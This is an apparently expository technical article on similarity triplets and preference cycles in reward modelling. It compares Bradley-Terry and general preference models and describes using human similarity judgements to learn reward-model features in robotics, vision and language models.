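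Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, made this idea into a diagnostic. For each item, they count how many others have it as their nearest neighbour, then average the squares of these counts. The result is 1 if every item is the nearest neighbour of exactly one other. It can't exceed 5 for points in a plane, but it is about 19 for "fruit" and its 20 examples.

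In 1986, Tversky and Hutchinson examined nearest neighbours in 100 data sets. Most perceptual data, such as judgements of colours or sounds, were compatible with a low-dimensional map. Many sets of concepts were not, because one item was the nearest neighbour of too many others. This was especially common when a set contained a category together with its members. Triplets can reveal this pattern, since they show which item is nearest to each anchor. But the pattern is evidence only against low-dimensional maps, because in a high-dimensional map one item can be close to all the others while those others remain far from each other.

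### Letting the metric change

Geometric models can accommodate a cycle by changing the feature weights with the anchor. The sorbet has the features lemon and frozen, the tart has lemon and pastry, and the cone has pastry and frozen. The squared distance between two items is the total weight of the features that only one of them has. If every weight is 1, all three squared distances are 2. If the weight of lemon doubles when the sorbet is the anchor, the squared distance to the tart stays at 2 because both items have lemon, and the squared distance to the cone rises to 3 because the cone lacks it. Doubling pastry for the tart and frozen for the cone reproduces the other two answers.

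Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, an influential theory of how people categorise things, uses attention weights of this sort. Yearsley and colleagues object that such weights can explain judgements only after the fact unless there is an independent way to predict them, and they say the same of Tversky's contrast model. They object similarly to Carol Krumhansl's proposal that people compare items within a subspace of shared attributes, such as communism for Russia and Cuba, because the theory doesn't specify which subspace people will use.

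The extra freedom also requires many more parameters. A map of 100 items in five dimensions has 500 coordinates. Giving each anchor its own weight for every dimension adds 500 parameters, while giving each anchor a full Mahalanobis metric adds 1,500. A simpler solution is to name the attribute in the question, for example by asking which dessert is more similar in flavour. Researchers can then fit one map for each attribute, although they must decide in advance which attributes matter.

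### Cycles in preferences

With preferences, the anchor is the person's ideal point $u$, so preferring A to B, B to C and C to A would require $d(u, A) < d(u, B) < d(u, C) < d(u, A)$, which is impossible. If the ideal point is fixed, such a cycle can only arise by mistake, whatever the metric or number of dimensions, and the same is true of any fixed reward.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if no member's preferences do. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These people's ideal points can all fit in a plane, with the responses at the corners of a triangle. They can't all fit on a line, because there the majority always agrees with the person in the median position. The ideal-point model is correct for each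 person, so the error comes from fitting one ideal point to everyone.

One person can also produce a cycle by changing criteria between comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, trace cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Someone might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is friendlier.

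Tversky reported the classic experiment on such choices in 1969. He offered people gambles that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning \$4.00. Some people took the larger prize when two gambles had nearly the same odds, but took the better odds when the odds differed clearly. Together, these habits can produce a cycle. He selected eight people who had shown this tendency in a preliminary session, and each made every choice 20 times.

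Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight people. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that most data of this kind are compatible with people whose ranking varies from one moment to the next but never contains a cycle.

The usual data for training reward models can't show how common cycles are, because they seldom include labels for all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt.

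### A model that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a reward model that doesn't rule out cycles. Their general preference model gives each response a vector instead of a score. In two dimensions, if response $i$ is at $(x_i, y_i)$ and response $j$ is at $(x_j, y_j)$, the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

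Swapping the responses reverses the sign (skew-symmetry), so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If every response has $y = 1$, the formula becomes $x_i - x_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with $x$ as the reward.

For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from $i$ to $j$. A response therefore beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind. Place rock, scissors and paper at equal intervals around a circle:

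| Response | Angle | Position | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) | Scissors |
| Scissors | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | Paper |
| Paper | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | Rock |

Each winning score is $\sin 120° \approx 0.87$, which gives a 70 per cent chance of winning. In training, Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1, which makes it ten times larger and raises the chance to over 99.9 per cent.

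With more dimensions, the model sums the scores from several such planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ dimensions can represent any set of preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 among $k$ responses. The proof gives each response its own pair of dimensions and stores half of its scores against the others as coordinates, like a lookup table. A perfect fit to a few responses is therefore no evidence that the space is real, as with ordinal embeddings.

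The preferences also do not determine distances in this space. Doubling every $x$ and halving every $y$ leaves all the scores unchanged, but it moves rock to (2, 0), scissors to (−1, 0.43) and paper to (−1, −0.43). The three were equally far apart before, but now scissors and paper are much closer to each other than to rock. Zhang and colleagues require vectors to have length 1, a convention that excludes the second arrangement.

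### What the experiments show

Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, in which an AI system had rated responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. They looked for three responses where, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty. They then removed the criteria, leaving only the preferences. The general preference model predicted 100 per cent of these preferences correctly on all four data sets, while a Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent.

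Any ranking of three responses contradicts at least one of the three preferences in a cycle, so a Bradley–Terry model can't exceed 66.7 per cent accuracy on them. The experiment shows that the new model can learn cycles, but it isn't evidence that people have cyclic preferences. If the labels had recorded the criterion behind each preference, an ordinary score for honesty and another for helpfulness would have fitted every preference in the example.

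On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general preference model raised average accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a 2-billion-parameter language model, and from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains don't show that the data contain cycles, because the model also has more outputs and a component that adjusts their weights to the prompt, which could improve its predictions of ordinary preferences.

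Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train chatbots. After three rounds, the chatbot trained with the general preference model had win rates about 1 to 4 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. But its responses were longer, and its length-corrected win rates were about 1 to 4 points lower than the other chatbot's.

### Choosing without a score

A scalar reward makes it easy to pick the best of 500 responses. If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response, since each one loses to another. Developers can average each response's scores against a set of competitors, but the winner then depends on which competitors are in the set. Suppose a language model produces rock 60 per cent of the time, and scissors and paper 20 per cent each. Against this mixture, the average scores are 0.35 for paper, 0 for rock and −0.35 for scissors. Training will make paper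 more common, and once paper is common enough, scissors will have the highest average.

One solution is a von Neumann winner, a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. For rock, paper and scissors, it is one third of each. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average of the language models from successive rounds of training approaches such a mixture. Raheja and Pochhi describe a related approach, Nash learning, which treats training as a game between two language models. They also cite a method in which the final model, rather than the average, converges to the solution.

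The mixture is a compromise. A user who receives rock would still prefer paper 70 per cent of the time.

### Separating noise from structural failure

Flip noise produces cycles at a predictable rate. Suppose the true order is $ab < ac < bc$ and each answer has probability $p$ of being reversed. A cycle appears if only the comparison of $ab$ with $bc$ is wrong, or if only the other two are wrong. The probability is

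$$p(1-p)^2 + p^2(1-p) = p(1-p).$$

When someone answers the same question twice, the two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Constant flip noise should produce cycles half as often. If repeated answers differ 32 per cent of the time, we should expect cycles in 16 per cent of sets of three items. A much higher rate of cycles would suggest that the answers don't fit a metric. If error rates vary between questions, noise can produce cycles in at most a quarter of sets, as long as people are no more likely to err when comparing the longest distance with the shortest than on either of the other two questions.

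To test a particular cycle, researchers can ask the same person its three questions repeatedly and take the majority answer to each. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, single answers produce a cycle 21 per cent of the time, while majorities of 21 answers do so less than 3 per cent of the time. As before, this works only if people don't answer from memory.

A different check works for anonymous labels. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so in a population of such people

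$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

Two-thirds of people across the three equal groups hold each preference, so the sum is exactly at the limit of 2. Independent flips can't push it above 2, and neither can people whose consistent rankings vary from moment to moment. If 80 per cent of people support each preference, the sum is 2.4, and at least 40 per cent of people would have to hold cyclic preferences. The same inequality applies to the three triplets in a similarity cycle, where a sum above 2 means the answers can't come from any mixture of people who each have their own metric. A sum below 2 doesn't rule out individual cycles, because other people's answers can lower the sum.

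If a cycle passes these tests, researchers can look for its cause by changing the question. They can ask again, naming one criterion to judge by. If the cycle disappears, a separate map or score for each criterion may be enough. They can also ask the same triplets within a different list of items to see whether the list affects the answers.

For reward models, the most direct test would be to have people label every pair in sets of three responses, more than once, and compare how well a scalar model and a general preference model predict held-out labels. Both models should have the same features and similar flexibility. Otherwise, as on RewardBench, the general preference model could do better for reasons unrelated to cycles.

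## Using similarity questions to learn a reward model's features

Preference labels barely constrain a reward model's feature space, but triplets can determine a space up to a similarity transformation. Developers could therefore collect both, first asking people which behaviours are alike and training a network to produce features that agree with the answers. They would then freeze these features and fit a reward to a small number of preference labels.

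Much of the work on this idea comes from robotics. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should make matching people's representations a goal in its own right, alongside teaching the robot its task.

### SIRL: which two movements are most alike?

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL* (similarity-based implicit representation learning), consider a robot that brings its owner coffee. On some days the owner wants it to carry a favourite mug low over the table in case the mug slips, and on others to keep the mug away from a laptop. The reward changes from day to day but always depends on features such as the mug's height and its distance from the laptop, so the robot only needs to learn these features once.

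In each question, a person watches three movements and picks the two that are most alike. No movement serves as the anchor. If the person picks $a$ and $b$ and leaves out $c$, the answer means that $ab < ac$ and $ab < bc$, which gives one triplet anchored at $a$ and another anchored at $b$. SIRL trains a neural network $\phi$ to minimise

$$\max\{0,\ \alpha + d(a,b) - d(a,c)\} + \max\{0,\ \alpha + d(a,b) - d(b,c)\},$$

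where $d(a,b) = \|\phi(a) - \phi(b)\|^2$ and $\alpha$ is a margin. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and the squared distances $ab$, $ac$ and $bc$ are 2, 5 and 1.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.5. Training then moves $a$ and $b$ closer together and $c$ away from $b$.

This is the hinge loss of soft ordinal embedding with squared distances. But an ordinal embedding gives positions only to the items in the questions, while SIRL's network can calculate a position for any new movement.

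Asking people to pick the closest pair among three items also hides some contradictions. Someone who answers three anchored questions about the lemon sorbet, the lemon tart and the ice cream cone can give answers that form a cycle. A single choice of the closest pair can't, because any choice fits some set of three distances. Contradictions in this format can appear only when people answer a question again or when several questions share items.

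### Results with simulated and real people

The main simulation used a robot arm and represented each movement as 2,037 numbers, which SIRL compressed to six. The simulated person cared about four features: the arm's height above the table, whether it held objects upright, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. For comparison, Bobu and colleagues also learned features from the same number of preference questions, answered by either one simulated person or several.

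With 1,000 questions, SIRL's features predicted the four true features more accurately than the alternatives did. They also led to more accurate rewards for 20 new sets of preferences. With 100 questions, SIRL had no advantage. Features from an untrained, random network often worked better than features learned from preference labels. The paper's explanation is that preference labels can teach the network features that merely correlate with the preferences in the training data.

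The simulation favours SIRL in one important way, because the simulated person judged similarity by exactly the four features that determined every reward.

In the human study, ten people answered 100 similarity questions each, and the researchers trained one shared network on all 1,000 answers. Each person then gave 100 preference labels for an assigned scenario, such as keeping the arm high because there was smoke in the kitchen. The researchers fitted a reward to 70 of these labels and tested it on the other 30.

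SIRL predicted the study's two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, with roughly half the error of a random network. It also predicted preferences better ($p = 0.025$), even for people whose similarity answers were left out of training ($p = 0.043$). But the improvement was much smaller than in the simulations. The random network also used none of the 1,000 similarity answers, so the study doesn't show whether 1,000 more preference labels would have helped as much.

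### What a known anchor adds

Suppose responses have ten known features, and everyone judges similarity by the same Mahalanobis metric $M$. For a triplet with anchor $i$, the difference between the two squared distances is

$$(x_i - x_j)^\top M (x_i - x_j) - (x_i - x_k)^\top M (x_i - x_k).$$

The only unknown is $M$, which has 55 separate entries, so one exact measurement from each of 55 people could determine it, if the questions were suitably varied. A preference label replaces $x_i$ with the person's hidden ideal point, which adds ten unknowns per person. This is why, in the result by Wang and colleagues, no number of people is enough if each compares at most ten pairs. With triplets, each new person adds information about $M$ without adding unknowns, provided that people share a metric for similarity. Lasting differences in how annotators rate similarity of meaning suggest that they may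 not.

Triplets still leave the rotation of the space free, but this does no harm to the reward. A linear head can rotate its weights $w$ to match, and the length of $w$ stays the same. What matters for the reward is the distances, because

$$|r(y_1) - r(y_2)| \le \|w\|\,\|\phi(y_1) - \phi(y_2)\|.$$

If training penalises large weights, responses that are close together must get similar rewards. One preference label then provides information about all the responses near the labelled ones, which is how good features can reduce the number of labels needed.

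### Alike in topic, opposite in value

The same inequality shows how similarity judgements could make a reward model less accurate. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat a minor burn. One response recommends cool running water, and another wrongly recommends butter. The two may have the same topic, length and tone, so people may well judge them more similar to each other than to a long response about when to see a doctor. If the features place them 0.1 apart, a reward gap of 2 requires a weight vector with a length of at least 20. A penalty on the weights discourages weights that large, so the reward model will tend to score the two responses almost equally. If they share a position, any reward head will give them the same score.

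In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested how far similarity helps in learning values. They used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. One group of people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and difficulty. The researchers also obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language and embedding models.

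A simple learning program then used one model's similarity scores as its only information about how the actions were related. It tried 25 of the actions, received people's ratings as rewards, and chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The program generally chose better when the model's similarity scores were closer to people's. The correlation between this closeness and the average reward was 0.63 for morality and 0.61 for integrity, but only 0.23 for enjoyability. For difficulty it was −0.24, which Wynn and colleagues don't consider statistically significant. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

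A control experiment shows that the best measure of similarity depends on the reward. It compared people's similarity ratings with a measure based only on the length of the descriptions. The table shows the average reward as the program learned.

| Reward | People's similarity ratings | Similarity in length |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80.0 | 44.1 |
| Length of the description | 70.2 | 80.4 |

In simulations, a sufficiently inaccurate set of similarities was worse than treating every action separately.

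Nobody told the raters in what respect to compare the actions. All the actions came from a data set about justice, so they may have differed most noticeably in their morality. Chatbot responses on many subjects may differ most noticeably in topic. Comparing only responses to the same prompt would remove most of that difference, but it wouldn't separate the two pieces of advice about burns.

### Naming the respect

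Researchers can also ask people to compare responses on a specific quality. For example, they could ask which of two responses is more like a third in how safe its advice is. The butter response should then be far from the one about running water.

There is little evidence on how well this works. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the annotators of 90 pairs of responses agreed much more about similarity of form than about overall similarity, but slightly less about similarity of meaning. So asking about a specific kind of similarity doesn't guarantee that people will interpret it the same way.

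Similarity questions can also be hard to answer when they name several features at once. Participants in the SIRL study knew which two features mattered, but some struggled to weigh one against the other when both changed. Asking about one feature at a time would avoid this, but would require a separate set of questions for each feature.

The most direct option is to ask people about value itself. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, a later robotics paper that cites SIRL, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask people to rank three videos of a robot. The best video becomes the anchor, and the second-best counts as more similar to it than the worst. The method trains visual features on these triplets, then rewards the robot for behaving like a demonstration the person approves of, so the demonstration acts as a visible ideal point.

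Tian and colleagues collected 20 rankings for each of three tasks on a real robot arm. The table shows how often the robot then behaved as the user wanted in 15 test situations.

| Task | Before alignment (%) | Value-based triplets, 20 rankings (%) | Ordinary reward model, 20 rankings (%) | Ordinary reward model, 60 rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cup by its handle | 20 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
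| Placing a fork in a bowl | 20 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Lifting a bag of chips by its edge | 40 | 70 | 40 | 40 |

With so few tests, a difference of 10 percentage points is only one or two situations, but the gains over an ordinary reward model with the same 20 rankings are much larger.

However, these triplets contain no information beyond the rankings. If we place the videos on a line in order of reward, every triplet holds, so the answers don't constrain the distance between two equally good movements. The advantage must come from how the method uses the rankings and from the demonstrations, which the ordinary reward model doesn't use. Demonstrations alone weren't enough in a separate simulation, where a robot arm had to push objects together to a goal area. With the same reward formula, the arm succeeded about 70 per cent of the time using features trained on 150 triplets, and at most about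 10 per cent using other visual features.

A question about value therefore gives us preference labels in another form, while a question about overall similarity may mostly measure topic. Questions about accuracy, tone or risk fall between these extremes. They concern things that affect the reward, and they could also add information about distances that preference labels lack.

### Training vision models on human triplets

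Triplets can improve the features of large models, at least for recognising images. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started with THINGS, a data set in which 12,340 people gave 4.7 million answers about photographs of 1,854 objects. Each person saw three photographs and picked the odd one out, which is equivalent to picking the most similar pair. The answers cover less than half a per cent of the roughly one billion possible sets of three.

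The researchers first fitted a linear transformation of an existing vision model's features to these answers. A penalty kept the transformation close to a uniform rescaling, so neighbouring photographs stayed close. This "teacher" model predicted 61.7 per cent of held-out answers. Guessing would get 33 per cent, and disagreement between people set an estimated ceiling of 66.7 per cent. The researchers then used the teacher to label ten million new sets of three images and trained other vision models on its predicted probabilities.

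To test these models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new human judgements. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the original models matched people's majority choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time, and the retrained models 66 to 69 per cent. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures before retraining, and near other animals afterwards.

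The new features also helped with tasks that didn't involve similarity judgements. When models learned to classify images from one example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. This supports the first stage of the approach, but image categories are an easier case than preferences. People tend to find animals more like other animals than like plants, so their similarity judgements follow the categories. Similarity judgements may not separate good advice from bad in the same way. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their models ignore context and differences between people.

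### Testing language models

For language models, researchers have mostly used triplets as a test. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared people and models on 30 words, using three-dimensional ordinal embeddings. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 77 models and 128 objects, such as "lion" and "banjo", in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked each model about 35,000 random triplets, fitted a 30-dimensional map to its answers, and measured how well that map could be rotated and rescaled to match one based on the THINGS data.

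They chose the number of triplets using the $dn \log n$ rule:

$$128 \times 30 \times \log_2 128 = 26{,}880.$$

The rule describes only how the number grows, so this calculation assumes a constant of 1 and a base-2 logarithm. A natural logarithm would give about 18,600. Studdiford and colleagues set aside a fifth of the answers for testing, which left about seven triplets per coordinate. Those held-out answers are a better check on the maps than the formula.

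Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. After accounting for other differences between the models, it raised the share of variance explained in the human map by 13 percentage points. In the few model families with suitable checkpoints, the match also tended to improve after direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. So training on preference labels may move a model's feature space closer to people's, even though the labels don't determine that space.

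But these maps come from the models' answers, and instruction-tuned models may simply be better at answering the question. A reward head uses a model's internal features, which could be arranged differently. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares internal features at different layers with people's majority answers to 2,555 word triplets, each judged by at least 17 people.

### Few triplets about responses

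Words and photographs are much simpler than chatbot responses, and triplet data on responses are scarce. The closest example is *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), in which annotators compared a reference story with two others. People wrote some of the stories, and language models wrote the rest. In one type of question, the reference was a model's story, and the other two were another story by the same model and a story by a different model. Such triplets can show whether a model's stories resemble one another, but not whether readers like them. To test the two-stage approach on a chatbot, researchers would need triplets and preference labels for the same responses, with enough of both to compare it with an approach that spends the whole budget on preference labels.
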